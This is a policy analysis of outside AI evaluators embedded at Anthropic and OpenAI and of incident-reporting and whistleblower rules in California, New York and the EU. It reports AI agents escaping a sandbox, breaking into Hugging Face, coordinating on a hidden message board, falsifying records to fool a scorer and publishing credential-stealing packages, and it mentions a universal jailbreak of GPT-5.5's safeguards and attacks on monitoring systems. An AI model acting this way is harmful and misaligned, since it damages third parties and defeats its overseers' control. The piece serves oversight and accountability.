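The fourth layer could be as important as the third. At OpenAI, two teams had seen the agents' message board before the Hugging Face break-in, but the leaders responsible for the response did not know about it. An evaluator who reported to a board committee could have alerted people with the authority to stop the tests.

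The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The signatories did not specify how outsiders should conduct their reviews, so a company could arguably meet the third requirement with a two-week visit from a consultancy. Altman's promise of employee-like access was much more demanding.

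### The dispute over publication

Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October, about three weeks after Amodei's pledge, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators.

The companies were afraid that evaluators would take trade secrets to their competitors. One idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work. Another was to bar evaluators from working at more than one developer at a time. But a worried engineer will probably say less with a colleague watching, and evaluators who can see only one company cannot compare it with others. There are also too few experts for each developer to have its own.

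Evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks in less damaging ways. METR (2026) describes a system with six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved know about a developer's unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name.

Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

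Much of the original report is consistent with these replies. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval over some evaluators' reports. OpenAI's narrower claim could be true even if the company removed much of the evidence for a conclusion, because the facts a company wants to keep secret are often the ones that show how risky a model is. For example, a training method that rewards agents for cheating may be both a trade secret and the cause of the danger.

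In September, evaluators published an open letter setting out their own minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories want evaluators to have independent control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

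The Hugging Face investigation gives some support to Chowdhury's concern. METR and Redwood stood by their findings, but said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. This worry influenced some of their decisions about how to draft, edit and redact the report.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR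 researchers employee-level access*.

Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when a question of risk really requires them. The exception matters because architecture can affect safety. For instance, a design that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it out would make the model harder to monitor.

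METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories that it set in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text. In return, the six METR evaluators keep their work secret, even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

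Newer evaluators get less. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators can publicly challenge |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, has a place in the first tier. It is examining the part of Anthropic's August risk report that deals with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has said that after this review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

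A trial period is reasonable for an evaluator that has never handled a developer's secrets. But a first-tier evaluator has neither the access nor the editorial freedom that Amodei promised in September. It also has a reason to please Anthropic, which decides whether to promote it. Readers of a favourable first-tier report should remember that Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one.

### OpenAI's four agreements

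On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It said they would also support its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each organisation has a separate task:

- **Apollo Research** has six people working within OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers. They will test four claims: that training did not encourage such subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
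- **METR** is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including behaviour that the company's tests and monitors missed. It can examine checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run, and it sets its own priorities within it. The two sides have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce** is spending six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. A further assessment of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, would include information on how test results affect decisions to release models.
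- **Goodfire** is using its interpretability tools to monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessment teams.

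OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with assessors, said assessors had deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The narrow tasks have advantages. Apollo's four claims are specific enough for readers to see whether its reports have answered them, and METR can study one training run more thoroughly than it could study a whole company in the same time. But, as thezvi points out, none of the four organisations is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and the Hugging Face investigation didn't cover this either. An assessor could confirm that OpenAI's monitors work well without learning whether staff stop a test when the monitors raise an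 alert.

### The terms compared

| | METR at Anthropic | The four organisations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Amodei promised a permanent presence | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce at first |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | A separate topic for each organisation |
| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI selects the staff, and assessors can ask for others |
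| Material withheld | Customer data, legally privileged information and architecture | Anything outside the agreed task, and Slack |
| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | Apollo publishes two reports, and Transluce cannot publish results on models used only internally |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR can publicly dispute | Confidential information, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
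| Funding | METR takes no payment | METR takes no payment, and OpenAI supplies computing power to Apollo and Transluce |

Anthropic gives METR better terms in nearly every respect than OpenAI gives its outside evaluators, but METR is the only organisation that has them. OpenAI has brought in specialists in deception, testing and interpretability, and it has agreed not to ask Apollo for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

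An unusual rule also limits what Apollo can publish from conversations with staff. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a required test, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and an auditor should look for a second source anyway. But OpenAI may control the logs that would provide the proof, and readers could learn that it refused to confirm something without learning what.

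### Evaluators' other business with the companies

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting company. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for the evaluation work. In their open letter, the evaluators said that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess.

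The arrangement fits poorly with Anthropic's principles. According to Clubic, Anthropic wants its evaluators to own no shares in it and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client's evaluation fees, but a harsh report could also endanger the two companies' joint business. Arthur Andersen was in a similar position at Enron, which paid it for both auditing and consulting.

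Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Anthropic says it hasn't settled the standards for access, reporting and funding, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. Until it does, Accenture's findings will be more convincing when they are unfavourable to Anthropic.

Goodfire's independence is also open to question. According to thezvi, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. To thezvi, Goodfire's new assignment looks much like contract work. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but people should not count this as an audit if the main readers of its findings are the staff whose work it examines.

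### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators. According to thezvi's summary, the stated reason was that the three researchers had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration.

The researchers have raised a different issue, saying that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's promise. Mikita Balesni wrote that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with the company for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. After the November announcement, Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

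Both sides could be right, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule and still describe the company's retreat accurately. OpenAI also has to be able to discipline people who leak secrets, or it could not safely let evaluators in. But the public doesn't know what information the three shared or whether sharing it did any harm.

The dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An employee with doubts about a test now has to consider whether telling an outsider could get them fired. Clear written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would help protect employees and the company's secrets.

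### What METR has found with inside access

METR had worked inside both companies before these agreements. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee also found new weaknesses. Both exercises required access beyond the companies' public products.

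METR has also published unfavourable judgements. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with the automation of AI research and judged that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, which METR thought had too few participants and poorly framed questions.

METR's largest investigation of this kind was its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which took about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and was published on 5 November. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the work began well before the embedded scheme and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The assessment still gives a good idea of what evaluators can learn from a long stay at a company.

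METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from using AI in research, and whether anything was likely to stop it. These questions relate to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human help. If such a process began, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone had prepared for them.

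thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of evidence, which includes test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and efficiency, measures of how much code staff produced, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. Two Anthropic researchers also met METR's team frequently and helped with the analysis. Anthropic refused a few requests for information it considered too sensitive.

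METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. At those two rates, a year of work would produce as much progress as about 16 months or three years at the earlier pace.

Part of the evidence was Anthropic's index of its models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress in messier work. Progress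 between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speedup look larger.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though it was very uncertain about this number. If the rate doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate.

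Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of how much AI helped them. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same amount. If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work 12-fold and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

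1 / ((1 − f) + f/12).

With *f* at 0.55, the result is only about 2. The rest of the work might include waiting for training runs to finish. So even if the staff were right about their own tasks, their answers would be compatible with METR's estimate.

METR saw no sign of a major obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months. However, it had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

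Inside access mattered here because, as thezvi notes, someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. The results also surprised METR's team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who had expected a figure between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year.

But the public cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic could redact anything in METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to publish its overall conclusions and say that they depended on redacted material. It acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal. Even the researchers at METR and Anthropic who saw the evidence were unsure how to interpret it.

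McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. Publishing the causes of a dangerous acceleration could indeed help it spread, but the same secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence Anthropic removed for each reason. A second group of experts could read the full report in confidence and say whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions, much as a group of cryptographers vouched that Anthropic's lattice findings were harmless.

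Anthropic allowed METR to publish all this shortly before a planned sale of shares to the public, but investors may welcome the news that a company is improving its products twice as fast. METR's companion review of Anthropic's August risk report is a better test of the company's willingness to let evaluators publish bad news. METR had read both the public and the private versions of the report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", as Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports.

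### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners. Regulators station these examiners inside large banks to spot dangerous behaviour early, because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic.

The greatest difference is in legal power. Under the National Bank Act, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Obstructing them is a crime. The agency can also fine a bank, remove its executives and order it to change its practices. METR has only the rights that Anthropic agreed to give it and cannot order Anthropic to do anything.

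Since 2006, American law has also let a bank show privileged documents, such as legal advice, to its regulator without losing the right to withhold them from other people. Anthropic has no comparable protection when it shares such documents with METR, so its decision to withhold them is understandable. Legislators could remove this obstacle if they wanted evaluators to see more.

Bank examiners are also more numerous. In 2012 the OCC told Congress it had about 65 examiners working at JPMorgan Chase. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs made a similar comparison in comments published by Global Security Mag, arguing that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. JPMorgan was far larger, with about 260,000 employees, so comparing the raw numbers is somewhat unfair to METR. But bank examiners can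 also use methods their agencies have developed over decades, while METR has to invent many of its own.

Regulators rotate examiners because people who work beside bankers for years may start to think like them. The OCC replaces the head of each large bank's examination team about every five years, and federal law bars senior examiners from taking a job at a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the agency. Rotation would be difficult for METR because the six people it has at Anthropic are about a sixth of METR's staff. Each replacement would also increase the number of people who know Anthropic's secrets.

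Even with these advantages, bank examiners have missed or mishandled serious problems. In 2012 traders in JPMorgan's London office lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had kept information from the OCC, and that the OCC had failed to follow up repeated breaches of the bank's own risk limits. The OCC also knew by 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices at Wells Fargo, where staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The OCC's own review in 2017 found that it had not acted on such warnings promptly and effectively.

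Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 with 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve concluded in its review that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they found. Evaluators embedded in AI companies could easily repeat these mistakes. They may overlook an important team, accept a reassuring explanation or report a fault that the company is slow to correct.

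Outside evaluators can publish their reports, unlike bank examiners, whose reports regulators normally keep confidential. That secrecy is easier to accept in banking because the agency that receives a report can order the bank to change. METR has no such power, so it relies mainly on publication to put pressure on a company that ignores its advice. When Anthropic redacts a METR report, it weakens that pressure and makes the findings harder for the public to check.

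## What governments are told and what they can test

Bank examiners have a legal right to demand a bank's records. Legislators have begun to regulate frontier developers, but most of their laws require only that companies send reports, without giving officials a right to inspect. American and British agencies also test frontier models under voluntary agreements. These reports and tests provide most of a government's regulatory visibility, its ability to know what developers are building, testing and using, including before release.

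### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company over this limit is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers have to produce four kinds of document:

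| Document | Deadline | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Review at least once a year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report on a new model, with summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement | By the day of release | The public |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | California's Office of Emergency Services |
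| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases |

Developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. A report can be very short. The developer has to give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it in a "short and plain statement" and say whether it involved internal use. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but doesn't have to.

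Officials may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. The public can't obtain the reports, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office will produce an annual report that combines and anonymizes the information. If only two or three incidents qualify in a year, readers may learn little more than how many there were.

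Only the attorney general can sue over violations, and the penalty for each is at most $1 million. That is 0.002% of what OpenAI has committed to spend on computing in 2026. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would break the law without risking this fine.

SB 53 may be most useful because it makes companies' promises enforceable. A large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own safety framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. The developer can still weaken the framework, as several have done, but it must publish the change and a justification.

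### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027 (Tam, *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*). Its scope and definitions are close to those of California's law, and it mainly adds a shorter deadline and a specialised oversight office. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the two laws and a newer one in Illinois as a set that looks deliberately coordinated.

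The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and presumes that a model is one if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which has more detailed rules. Signatories send their safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

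| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| What the public sees about incidents | Annual combined figures | Annual report by the office | No regular publication |
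| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Only the European fines rise with a company's annual sales. A developer with sales of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million.

The deadlines run from when the company finds out. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had been inside Hugging Face. If all three sets of rules had been in force and had covered the break-in, OpenAI would have had to report it to New York by 23 July, the AI Office by 25 July and California by 4 August. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so these deadlines wouldn't have sped up disclosure much. They also wouldn't have helped in the previous week, when OpenAI didn't know about the break-in because it wasn't running its monitors on the tests. A law that punishes late reporting but not poor monitoring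 gives a company some reason not to look for incidents.

### Whether California's law covered the Hugging Face break-in

SB 53 recognises four types of critical safety incident, and the break-in failed to qualify under the first three because nobody died or was hurt and the damage was too small:

| Type of incident | Further condition | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission | It results in death or bodily injury | No injury |
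| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | The risk is of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Far too little damage |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | It causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | The deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and happens outside a test designed to elicit it | Debatable |

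The agents' conduct was the kind that worried the legislators. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes both cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But the agents did not cause harm on the scale the definition requires. According to a California Assembly analysis, earlier versions of the bill were broader, and an amendment limited some types of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

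KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a second reason, that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion appears only in the fourth type and applies only to tests meant to make a model deceive its developer, whereas ExploitGym tested hacking. So OpenAI couldn't have relied on it merely because the agents were taking a test.

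Under the fourth type, OpenAI would have had to decide whether the agents had deceived it and whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Some agents had falsified records, but the outside investigators found that they did so to fool an automated scorer. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published with its recommendations for amending SB 53, points out that a developer can't judge that kind of risk with confidence. A company that is unsure whether it has to report an embarrassing accident will probably decide that it doesn't have to.

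It is also unclear whether the main model was legally a frontier model, because OpenAI hasn't published how much computation its training took. The Institute for Law & AI's proposal would avoid this question by requiring frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, including those still in training. It would also base the duty to report on events a company can observe rather than on judgements about risk. Such events would include a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not anyone is harmed.

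This would be a great improvement, though it could produce many reports. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. An emergency agency with few AI specialists would need a way to separate minor escapes from serious ones. The proposal would let officials compel records and testimony, send outside experts to examine a company's systems, and publish what they find. SB 53 grants none of these powers, although the attorney general has general powers to investigate.

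A wider duty to report would also make a company's silence more informative. When KQED reported on the break-in, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed cases of models escaping containment. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI might have had no such cases, or might not have disclosed them. If the law had required them to report escapes, their silence would have meant either that they had found none or that they were breaking the law.

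### Why OpenAI told European regulators

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but the AI Act's wording didn't clearly require it to. The Act makes developers report "serious incidents" without undue delay. It defines these as incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only serious harm to property might have applied, but "property" in this context seems to mean physical objects.

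The definition of a serious incident fits general-purpose models badly because the Act's drafters wrote it for AI systems built for a particular purpose, such as sorting job applications. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but kept the old definition.

The European Commission has tried to fill the gap. Its guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, requires a report if a model's involvement led to such a breach. Neither document binds the courts. The Institute for Law & AI thinks they cover attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, partly because they mention models that copy their own weights out of a secure environment.

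OpenAI seems to have read the duty more narrowly in another case. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and keys. OpenAI didn't report this to the AI Office. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Clearer guidelines could settle whether companies have to report such attacks.

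Companies may also report more if they have less to fear from it. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Institute for Law & AI suggests going further and protecting companies from sanctions for incidents they report, as happens in aviation. Such protection would have to exclude recklessness, or a developer could switch off its safeguards, let its agents attack somebody and avoid a penalty by reporting the attack.

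The AI Act lets European regulators share information from these reports with their American counterparts. American officials could therefore learn from the EU about an accident in San Francisco that California's law didn't require anyone to report.

### Models that stay inside the company

SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a company makes a model available to others, and giving it to an outside evaluator doesn't count. The internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack would therefore never have needed a report, however widely OpenAI used it internally.

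Other parts of SB 53 do cover internal deployment. A large developer has to explain in its framework how it reviews risks before using a model extensively in its own work, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it deals with models that try to get around oversight. It must also send the state quarterly summaries, but only of "any assessment" it makes, so a company that assesses its internal models less thoroughly has less to report. The state can't share these summaries the way it can share incident reports.

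The Institute for Law & AI proposes replacing the summaries with quarterly reports on every category of catastrophic risk and on the automation of AI research. Companies would also have to update the state within 24 hours if a risk rose well above the level they had last reported. These rules would require companies to investigate and would give officials reports they could compare over time. METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report understated its acceleration suggests that someone would still need to check the reports.

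Internal models are a problem in Europe too, because the AI Act mainly applies to models on the EU market, and lawyers disagree about how far it applies before release. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, and the Institute for Law & AI argues that Sol's part in the attack was enough to bring the incident under the Act. The report then had to include the internal model, because it was the main attacker. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for reporting nothing.

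### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell a government about problems that their company hasn't reported. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or to use contracts to prevent such reports. If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the person who made the report every month, and inform their directors every quarter, except any director whom the report accuses.

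The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed agents using a secret message board might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, but it helps less when dangerous conduct is legal.

SB 53 also protects employees only when they report to certain recipients, including the attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors and certain colleagues with the authority to investigate. Journalists and outside evaluators aren't on the list, so after the dismissals at OpenAI, its remaining staff can't assume that the Act would protect them if they spoke frankly to METR. The Act's definition of who is protected refers only to employees, so evaluators who work inside a company for another organisation probably have no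 protection under it.

New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU's general whistleblower directive covers violations of the AI Act and protects contractors as well as employees.

Legal rights may not help much if people are afraid to use them. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute gives Meta reasonable marks for its written whistleblowing policy but judges that Meta undermines the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. An employee deciding whether to speak out would probably pay more attention to how Meta had treated a critic than to the policy.

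### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

Legislators face what Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in policies that don't work, but waiting for better evidence could expose people to serious harm. *Trust but Verify*, their November report from the Carnegie Endowment, explains SB 53 as a way to produce that evidence. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose what they do. Government bodies then check the companies' claims and use what they learn to write better rules.

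The phrase comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote for the governor before the legislature passed SB 53. John Bailey makes a similar case for the law from the conservative side in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

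SB 53 relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Events in 2026 support this objection. California learned about the Hugging Face break-in from an announcement, and it is now suing OpenAI partly over the details of other incidents.

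Singer and colleagues accept that the law is only a first step. They want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for the full automation of AI research. They treat the law as an experiment, which is one of the report's strengths, but such an experiment works only if the state collects data on the failures it is worried about. Under the present definition of a critical safety incident, California could truthfully report none for a year in which AI agents broke into several organisations.

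CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that on 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to widen incident reporting to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and how to require a way of shutting models down. He had vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement two years earlier.

The agencies answered in November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises their main recommendations. Under these, the state would set baseline standards itself and companies would report more incidents. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement. Legislators would still have to turn these proposals into law. The power to order a shutdown goes far beyond receiving reports, and to use it well, officials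 would need much better information than SB 53 now gives them.

### What government testers do

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute both test frontier models. Both had "safety" in their names until 2025. They focus on national security risks, such as models helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Testers measure what a model can do and try to get past the safeguards meant to prevent misuse.

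Both bodies depend on voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI's predecessor signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, to get access to major new models before and after release. Neither body can make a company hand over a model, wait for results, fix a fault or keep an unsafe model off the market. Government testers have some advantages over private ones, because they can use classified knowledge about weapons and attackers and don't need income from the companies they test.

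Because access is voluntary, companies can also choose which agencies get it. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the British institute had access. America's National Security Agency apparently did too, but the US civilian cybersecurity agency reportedly did not. Foreign central banks and intelligence agencies worried that they were at a disadvantage.

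The limits were clearest with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The British institute found it the most capable model yet on individual hacking tasks. It could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI still planned to release a version to the public, relying on safeguards that would make the model refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users and reserve some abilities for people the company had vetted.

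The institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting past those safeguards on a wide range of requests. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and said its outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. But the institute could not properly test the final version, so it had to rely on OpenAI's account of the fix.

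The test was still useful, because OpenAI learned of a serious weakness before release. The repair may have worked, and OpenAI also monitors users and bans those who trigger too many alerts. Transformer objects that OpenAI alone decided whether the evidence was good enough. Requiring developers to give testers a few days with the final safeguards would address much of this objection without giving testers a veto. It would delay some releases, and lawmakers would have to decide which later changes required another test, since developers adjust their safeguards all the time.

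### American policy in 2026

Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?* (2026) describes the Trump administration's approach to AI developers before June as laissez-faire. That began to change on 2 June, when the president signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". According to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), the order commits the government to working with companies to secure public and private computer systems and to protect American technology from theft. It also gives federal agencies 30- and 60-day deadlines to strengthen their cybersecurity.

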